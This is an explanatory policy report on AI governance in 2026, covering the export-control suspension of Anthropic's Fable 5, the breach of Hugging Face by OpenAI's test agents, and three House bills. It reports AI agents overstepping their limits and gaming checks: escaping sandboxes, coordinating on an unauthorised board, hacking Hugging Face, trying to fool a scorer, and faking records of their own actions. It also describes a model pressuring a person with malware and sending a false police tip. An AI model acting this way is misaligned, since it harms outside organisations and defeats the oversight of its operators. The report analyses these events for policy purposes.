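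The broadest theory is that access to the running model is a release of its technology. The bureau's past decisions weaken this theory. In 2016 it explained that potential access alone does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The Harvard Law Review essay anticipates that the government will point to distillation, which needs only ordinary access. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation may not make access to a model a release.

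In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein writes that the House thought the bill necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered such use. He considers the government's authority plausible but unsettled, while the Harvard Law Review calls the access theory "a considerable stretch". The Commerce Department also had no ready-made control category for model weights, because the administration had rescinded the 2025 rule that would have created one.

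### Why Americans lost access too

The order did not bar American users, but Anthropic shut them out too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address suggests where a person is but not their nationality, so a user in Chicago may be Canadian. The company had 90 minutes to comply, and each wrong guess could have been an offence.

Business customers made it even harder to sort users by citizenship. Many build a model into their own software, and their employees' requests reach Anthropic through the customer's account. Anthropic would have had to know the citizenship of every employee and contractor behind each account, or trust its customers to check. Greenberg Traurig warned that a sales platform or coding tool might call an export-controlled model without its users knowing.

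Legion LegalTech is an American company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, but some of its software developers are Canadians working in Canada. Even if Anthropic had kept the service open to Americans, Legion would have had to cut off those developers. The law firm Steptoe wrote more generally in *The Weekly Inference* that global firms might end up deciding who may use which tool by citizenship rather than by job.

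Foreign customers lost access overnight. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of Parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had been using the model for vital research. A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. Two French politicians, Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau, described the cutoff as a wake-up call and urged Europeans to support their own AI companies, such as Mistral.

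### A misuse problem and a border power

The stated danger was that someone could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use it for a cyberattack. That is the risk posed by the customer in the hospital example, and the direct precautions are to strengthen the safeguards and monitor accounts for misuse. A user's nationality has little to do with this risk. Under the order's terms, a criminal in Ohio could have kept using Fable 5, while a nurse in Toronto and a British safety researcher at Anthropic could not.

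An export control makes more sense against foreign intelligence services, the danger Lutnick named. But a control aimed at them could have been limited to a few countries, and Anthropic would still have had to identify their agents, who are unlikely to give their real nationality. The order protected against American criminals only because Anthropic couldn't block just the people it covered.

The administration used export controls because it could impose them immediately. It had no statute for recalling an unsafe AI model, and its own executive order made review voluntary, but export law let the commerce secretary act on a Friday afternoon. The justification mixed the language of security and safety. Lutnick's letter cited military intelligence, while Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of "safety".

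Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes a wider shift in which officials worry less about who possesses a model and more about who may use it. Companies then have to judge users' identity and intentions, although they make money from more users. With a standard for safeguards, they would at least know what level of protection is enough. Anthropic proposed the beginnings of one on 30 June, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

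| | Commerce Department order | Proposed jailbreak framework |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A letter from the commerce secretary | A newly discovered jailbreak |
| What it regulates | Access by foreign nationals | How a developer responds |
| Who enforces it | The Commerce Department | Nobody |
| What is public | Nothing officially, though Bloomberg published the letter | The draft criteria |
| What happens on a breach | Criminal and civil penalties | No set penalty |

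On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low for added capability and breadth. It might score higher for ease, since Anthropic described the technique as simple. The framework would have given the two sides specific points to argue about, but a company scoring its own product has an incentive to score in its own favor, and the proposal includes no outside body to overrule it.

### Criteria, reasons and appeal

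Lutnick named a general danger without giving the evidence for it, and he did not identify a standard that Fable 5 had failed. Anthropic therefore could not tell what would satisfy him, and other developers could not tell whether their models were at risk. His letter explained how to apply for a licence, but Rasser found it unclear whether Anthropic had adequate recourse against the decision.

In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power in an essay days earlier, with decisions based on third-party assessments and protected against political favouritism. A company with Anthropic's resources would probably cope with such a process better than a small competitor,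 but the position was consistent with what Anthropic had asked for before the order.

Without stated reasons or criteria for the order, nobody could rule out a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California later found that the designation was retaliatory, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. In a parallel case, a divided appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber skills, which is hard to explain if the skills were the concern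 but makes more sense if officials were reacting to Anthropic's alleged refusal to fix the fault.

Rasser, writing in a national-security magazine, argues that even a sound technical case needs a proper procedure, because otherwise the government is taking one company's word over another's. His argument does not rely on the retaliation theory. He wants Congress to create an agency that reviews AI security, follows the same process for every developer, and has emergency powers in proportion to the problem. Critics would expect the industry to capture such an agency, or politicians to misuse it. He replies that a private company's unvalidated claims already decided a public outcome in the June order.

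### Acting first and asking later

There is a reasonable case for acting before the facts are settled. The government can lift a suspension, but it cannot undo a cyberattack or retrieve answers that a foreign service has already collected. Loveless makes this case from an export lawyer's perspective in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access and settle the technical merits later. Officials also had good reason not to publish a working method of attack.

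Anthropic had encouraged the alarm by calling its earlier Mythos model too dangerous for general release. It then sold a version of the next Mythos model to the public. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, as saying that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes the description.

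The need for speed justifies a short suspension better than an open-ended one. Lutnick could have set a date for review, or ordered experts to compare the models with others within a few days. He could also have kept the details from the public while sharing them with Anthropic, which needed them to repair the fault.

The order also took the models from people who were using them for defence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift it. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe argues from long experience in the field that attackers can already break into most networks when they choose to, so new tools add little to their success. He argues that short-staffed defenders, however, could use AI agents to find and repair faults on a scale they have never managed. He compares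 the order to attempts to restrict encryption in the 1990s, and thinks the benefits to defenders proved greater in that case too.

Saxe's main evidence is that AI has not yet caused a visible surge in successful attacks. That is reassuring about the earlier models, but Fable 5 had been available for only three days when the government acted. He accepts that evidence could one day justify locking down a frontier model. The order is also harder to justify if Anthropic's comparison is right, because an attacker could have done the same thing with one of the weaker models that stayed online.

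### How the order ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often than before. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment apparently covered both the old and new safeguards, which makes the original emergency harder to understand.

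The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for joint research. Some of these promises continued existing work. Neither side has said whether they were a condition of lifting the order.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, so access now depended more on whether an employer was trusted than on an employee's nationality. After 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have Mythos 5. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, Lutnick said that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" it, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's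 Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. An order restricting foreign nationals had led to the government approving the model for everyone, which is close to the licensing that the administration said it did not want.

The courts never tested the theory. Legion sued on 23 June, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. Anthropic did not join the suit and thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter, perhaps because it still needed the department's permission. Sawicki's (2026) *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims after the order was lifted.

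The Commerce Department does not appear to have used the theory against another model since. But no judge has rejected it and Congress has not limited it, so a commerce secretary could try it again. Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, sued because he thought the order set a dangerous precedent. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, he asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

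## Whether the Hugging Face breach was loss of control or a cyberattack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the breach, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. The two reports agree on most of the facts, but people have disagreed about whether to treat the breach as a security problem or a safety problem.

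### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full skill. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, and each was supposed to work alone.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging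 Face reported in its own technical account, summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with such tests.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of making contact, the agents had a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

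Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The investigators could read the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. Some agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their assignment but joined in anyway, while others refused. One paused, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

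The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They were unpaid but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and they relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, and wanted the law to require it if companies refused.

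### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the breach first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company had detected an intrusion earlier that week, partly with its own AI tools, and had reported it to law enforcement. The company did not know whose model the attacker was using. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe.

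On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents inside the company's network. The agents gained administrator access to a research cluster the same day. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. OpenAI warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with a break-in. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) highlights this exchange as how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the break-in.

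OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

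The responders appear to have treated the July episode as an ordinary security fault. OpenAI later wrote that it had not yet understood what the agents' behaviour implied for containment or for alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend). Before restarting the test, a team looking for a misbehaving model would probably have asked why the agents kept attacking the service. The responders closed the known holes, and the agents found new ones within days.

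### An intrusion with no intruder

The breach resembles the third version of the hospital example, in which an agent breaks in without instructions. No foreign state, criminal or thief took part. Unlike in that example, OpenAI had told its agents to attack software, but only the software in the test. From OpenAI's side, the agents acted outside their authorised scope, which both academic schemes class as a safety failure.

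Hugging Face responded to the breach as it would have to an attack by a criminal gang. Its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. When they asked commercial frontier models to analyse the attack, the models' safety measures blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, instead.

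Under the International AI Safety Report's strict definitions, the breach may have been neither a cyberattack, because nobody meant harm, nor loss of control, because OpenAI was able to shut the agents down. OpenAI stopped the evaluations soon after the alert and reported the model family shut down by 23 July. In the looser sense most people use, the breach was loss of control, since the agents acted against their operators' intentions for 11 days before anyone stopped them.

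### The names and the remedies

Before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. OpenAI used similar language on 21 July, when it filed its announcement under "Security" and called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident". By 26 August, OpenAI was also calling the breach a "warning shot" about loss of control and tracing it to misaligned behaviour. Its technical report has separate chapters on the lessons for security and for alignment.

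Hugging Face's view of the attacker softened once the facts were known. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues use "hacking incident" in their title and "misalignment incidents" in their text. Their co-author Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), called the incident a major warning shot and said it might be the last.

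Officials mostly described the breach in security terms, but they complained about the developer's conduct. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* calls it an "AI security breach" and argues that OpenAI failed to test and deploy its technology responsibly. It also says that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, which is misleading because the agents escaped from an internal test. A legislator who relied on that account might write a rule about releases, which would not have covered this breach.

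On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses both "cyberattack" and "loss of control". It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

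According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company took "misaligned model activity" seriously and that every major AI laboratory faced the same challenge. A company facing a lawsuit would normally prefer to blame an attacker, but here there was none. By calling the activity "misaligned", OpenAI can at least present the breach as an unsolved problem of the whole field, whereas Bonta presents it as negligence with the word "foreseeable".

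Security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the breach to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. A jury convicted the worm's author, Robert Morris, but he had released it on purpose. Prosecutors would probably struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face. Schneier also observes that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the breach would have been an international crisis. The agents' conduct could have been identical in that case, so only the developer's nationality would have made it a matter of national security.

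Other security specialists saw less that was new in the breach. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends familiar precautions, such as isolating systems that run code and giving each account as little access as possible. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses on the missed warnings, and IANS's advisers wanted to know what standards and governance the industry should adopt.

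| Who | Name for the event | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | An intrusion by an autonomous attacker | Repair the flaws, replace credentials, tell law enforcement |
| OpenAI, 21 July | A cyber incident | Stricter controls on infrastructure, with some work on alignment |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Misalignment and a failure of safeguards | Isolation, monitoring, changes to training and a pause |
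| IANS | A failure of incident response | Common standards and better governance |
| Schneier | Possibly a crime | Prosecution |
| California Attorney General | A foreseeable cyberattack | A court order and civil penalties |

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones to find out what "motives" drove an agent and how its training produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or check it. Investigators in a conventional security inquiry could identify every flaw the agents used without learning either of these things.

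### Stronger walls, different training

OpenAI adopted both kinds of remedy. On the security side, it built more isolated sandboxes and put two independent layers of network control around high-risk work. It also contained the model mainly responsible by securing its weights with protections normally used against theft.

On the alignment side, the developer changed what it rewards in training. Its investigators found that attempts to probe computer systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and were sometimes rewarded. Some new exercises reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and others teach them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

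Neither remedy is enough alone. OpenAI had tested the old sandbox, and agents still got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Better training lowers the rate of bad behaviour, but a low rate is not very reassuring when thousands of agents run at once and one can recruit the others. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an unauthorised message board, independently of the rest. In a test with 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000, or about 86%. If better training cut each agent's chance a hundredfold, the figure would fall to about 2% per test, but the chance of at least one such board across 35 tests would still be about half.

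OpenAI's third remedy was to require a second system to monitor the chains of thought of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, although it adjusted those monitors knowing what had happened. It also found that agents attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often under ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. But evaluators often remove such protections to learn what a model can do without them. Policies based on a cyber test, such as the June executive order, also depend on somebody running dangerous tests safely.

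OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, while staff tested the safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. Holding a run for these reasons comes close to requiring a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to train or use. OpenAI judges its own argument, as Anthropic does under its similar promise to delay some models. A regulator could require an outsider to judge it, but would then need staff who understand how training shapes behaviour as well as staff who can inspect a computer network.

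In late September OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its unauthorised behaviour, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Stronger containment at the laboratory could not have solved that problem, because customers would have used the model for their own work.

### The model as an untrustworthy employee

Security specialists already use the term "insider threat" for harm from someone with legitimate access. By this analogy, a company should treat a misaligned model like an untrustworthy employee, giving it only the access each task requires, logging what it does, and never relying on its good intentions. SANS comes close to this approach when it advises watching for automated accounts that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human".

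The analogy fits much of what happened. OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials for the internal software service, and the agents used them to build the first message board in May without exploiting any flaw. Defenses against outsiders would not have stopped them. The missed warnings also resemble ordinary cases of employee fraud, where several people each notice something odd but nobody connects the observations.

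Treating a model as an insider threat lets officials act before researchers agree on why models misbehave. An employer can require two signatures on a large payment without knowing why some employees are dishonest. This framing may also be the easiest way for a government that distrusts talk of superintelligence to take loss of control seriously.

But requiring two signatures works because two employees are unlikely to be dishonest in the same way. Copies of one model share the same training and so, to a large extent, the same weaknesses, which means that having one copy check another may not give a company an independent check. Hundreds of agents joined the attack within days, and one agent's approval was enough to overcome another's doubts. Agents can also pool their discoveries faster than any group of human conspirators could.

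Vetting and deterrence don't transfer to models either, because a model has no debts for a spy to exploit and no career to lose. Its developer also shaped its character through training, whereas an employer usually hires adults whose characters are already formed. Treating the model purely as a suspect can distract from the training that rewarded its behaviour and from the managers who approved the test. Bonta objects to the "rogue" story for much the same reason.

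In other respects, a developer has powers that no employer has. It can read much of a model's reasoning, retrain the model, or shut down every copy. Monitoring the reasoning depends on accurate records. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had experimented on a small scale with faking the record of their own actions. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs used for monitoring, and that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer rather than human reviewers.

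### Other test breaches in 2026

Anthropic, Meta and Google also acknowledged that their models had entered real systems without permission during research or testing. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI's agents worked around restrictions, while the other three companies blamed test environments left connected to the internet by mistake.

In Meta's case, the mistake was by Irregular, the testing company whose staff helped write the research agenda on AI security priorities. A Meta model then exploited a flaw in an outside service and changed another company's internal systems. An Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*. Both breaches look like security lapses because correct settings would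 have prevented them, but those settings would only have hidden that these models would attack real organisations to finish a task.

More cases emerged in the autumn. Anthropic disclosed that during a test by the British AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 had invented identities to pressure a real person into accepting malware. It was hard to divert even after the company told it that it was dealing with real people. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, but the police system marked the tip as spam. No computer was compromised in that case, so "cyberattack" would be the wrong word, whereas "acting outside its authorised scope" covers both cases.

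OpenAI kept expanding its review of its own agents and notified more than 100 organisations that they might have been affected. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks.

The complaint also describes an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences. An agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until staff intervened.

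## Three bills in Congress and the agency each would put in charge

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills on frontier AI. A third followed on 10 November. All three have sponsors from both parties and would turn voluntary arrangements into legal duties, but each would put a different agency in charge. The lead agency would be the Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act, the National Security Agency (NSA) under the American AI Security Act, and the Department of Homeland Security under the AI Kill Switch Act. None had passed either chamber by the start of December.

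### The FRONTIER Act: Commerce, audits and incident reports

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a U.S. House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its duties grow with the developer's size over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law.

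The bill mainly regulates developers' procedures. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they had. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether the plan was good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Assessors would have to decide for themselves how to weigh, for example, faster drug research against a small chance of an epidemic.

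The sponsors define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model might do so by helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The definition therefore includes both misuse and loss of control. The duties also apply to models that a developer uses only internally.

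Developers would have to report a "critical safety incident" to the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. If anyone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The bill classes both loss of control and the theft of model weights as safety incidents, so an official whose title includes the word "security" would receive reports of theft under the label "safety."

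The public would see the risk plans, a report on each new model and redacted versions of the audits. Developers could remove trade secrets and security details but would have to describe and justify what they removed. Incident reports would stay confidential, but a yearly report to Congress and the president, starting by January 2028, would include anonymised totals.

Fines for most violations could reach $1 million a day. Over a year, fines at that rate would take more than a fifth of the average annual revenue of a company that only just qualified as very large, but less than 1% for a company with $40 billion in annual revenue. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue.

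The commerce secretary's emergency power is more of a threat to rich developers. The secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

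These limits address most of the complaints about the order that took Fable 5 offline. Under the FRONTIER Act, Howard Lutnick would have had to give a basis for the order and criteria for ending it. Trahan's office describes the emergency power as the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But in June Lutnick justified the order by citing diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could presumably do the same under export law.

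### The American AI Security Act: NSA review before release

A bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would divide the work between two agencies. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, and the NSA would examine the models. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

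The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to check a model for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects developers from endless delay, but it also means a dangerous model could be released because an understaffed agency didn't finish its review in time.

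The bill would make the June executive order's voluntary review compulsory and extend it beyond cyberattack. MeriTalk's list of review subjects does not include loss of control. Gottheimer and Lawler cover autonomous agents in a separate proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, develop ways for organisations to track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. The two congressmen would therefore put an intelligence agency in charge of misuse and a standards agency in charge of misbehaving agents.

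Commerce would presumably publish its regulations, but the public might learn little from the NSA's reviews except that a model had come out. The chief sanction would be delaying or refusing a release. MeriTalk's account does not mention fines.

### The AI Kill Switch Act: a shutdown order from Homeland Security

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a U.S. House bill, applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. It covers companies that offer such a system through a hosted or similar service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that only publishes the system's weights for download is not covered, perhaps because nobody can switch off copies running on other people's machines.

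Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the bill as an amendment to the law on CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency. CISA's director would exercise most of the powers the bill gives the Homeland Security secretary. Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to require covered companies to keep the ability to stop a system from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts, or shut the system down.

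Companies would report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The term includes cases in which a system sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction, hides its actions from a monitor, or behaves in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this definition could cover trivial errors, such as a shopping agent buying the wrong brand of coffee, though officials would have little reason to act on them.

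After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, Homeland Security could order a response in proportion to the incident, from limiting some users' access to a full shutdown. The homeland security secretary would first have to determine that a covered incident "has occurred". This makes the power narrower than news reports such as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident* suggest, since they describe it as applying to systems capable of causing catastrophic harm. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act earlier, on an impending danger.

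The developer could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the developer could take its case to a federal appeals court. Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million. Congress would receive a report on every order. Non-public information submitted by companies would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws at every level of government.

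### Why these agencies

Gottheimer gave the most direct reason for his choice. According to MeriTalk, he argued at a public event on 17 November that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He has a point about weapons, because an examiner needs to know what governments already know, much of which is secret, to judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen or a cyberattack is new.

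Lieu's published reasons are more about why the government needs the power to shut down models than why Homeland Security should hold it. He said that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, which Lieu's office reproduced, quotes Moran as saying that stewardship means "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build". Homeland Security is a plausible choice because a sudden shutdown could hurt hospitals or utilities that rely on a model, and the bill directs the department to consider that risk. But CISA also needs staff, and in November Senate appropriators proposed more than $60 million to fill its critical posts.

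The FRONTIER Act's sponsors emphasised limiting the burden on industry. Obernolte said that rules must keep pace "without undermining American innovation", and his co-sponsor Scott Franklin stressed that they would spare start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Commerce Department suits that aim because it already deals with the companies through CAISI. But it also promotes American industry, and CAISI's tasks include resisting foreign regulation. After CAISI's upheavals in 2026, the department would also need to rebuild the expertise that made it an obvious choice.

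Putting AI governance inside the security agencies would limit who else could check their work. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general who thought a company had removed too much from an assessment could ask for a review of the redactions. An outsider is unlikely to have any such recourse against a classified finding. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own uses for a model that finds unknown flaws, which could conflict with its duty to recommend safeguards. An agency focused on adversaries may also pay less attention to a model that misbehaves when no adversary is involved.

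In 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing of frontier models by the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the tests would cover weaponisation by foreign adversaries as well as loss of control and "scheming behavior". The department is used to handling secrets, yet its proposed remit was wider than the one Gottheimer and Lawler chose for the NSA, so secrecy does not require a narrow list of dangers.

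| | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training; more duties for bigger developers | Planned release of a covered or substantially modified model | More than $100 million in computing and $500 million in yearly revenue; a covered incident for orders |
| What it regulates | Risk plans, audits, incident reports and internal use | Release of models, after a review of cyber, chemical, biological and radiological capabilities | The ability to slow or stop a system; reports of incidents |
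| Who enforces it | Commerce, the US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in | Commerce writes the rules; the NSA reviews models | Homeland Security, mostly through CISA |
| What is public | Plans, model reports and redacted audits, but not incident reports | Probably the rules, but not the reviews | Voluntary shutdown standards; reports on orders go to Congress |
| What happens on a breach | Up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day or prosecution for defying an emergency order | Delay or refusal of release | Up to $2 million a day; up to $20 million a day for defying an order |

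### The bills applied to the Hugging Face breach

Lieu and Moran cited the breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, but their bill might not have applied to it. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raised this problem and also noted that OpenAI had not released the model.

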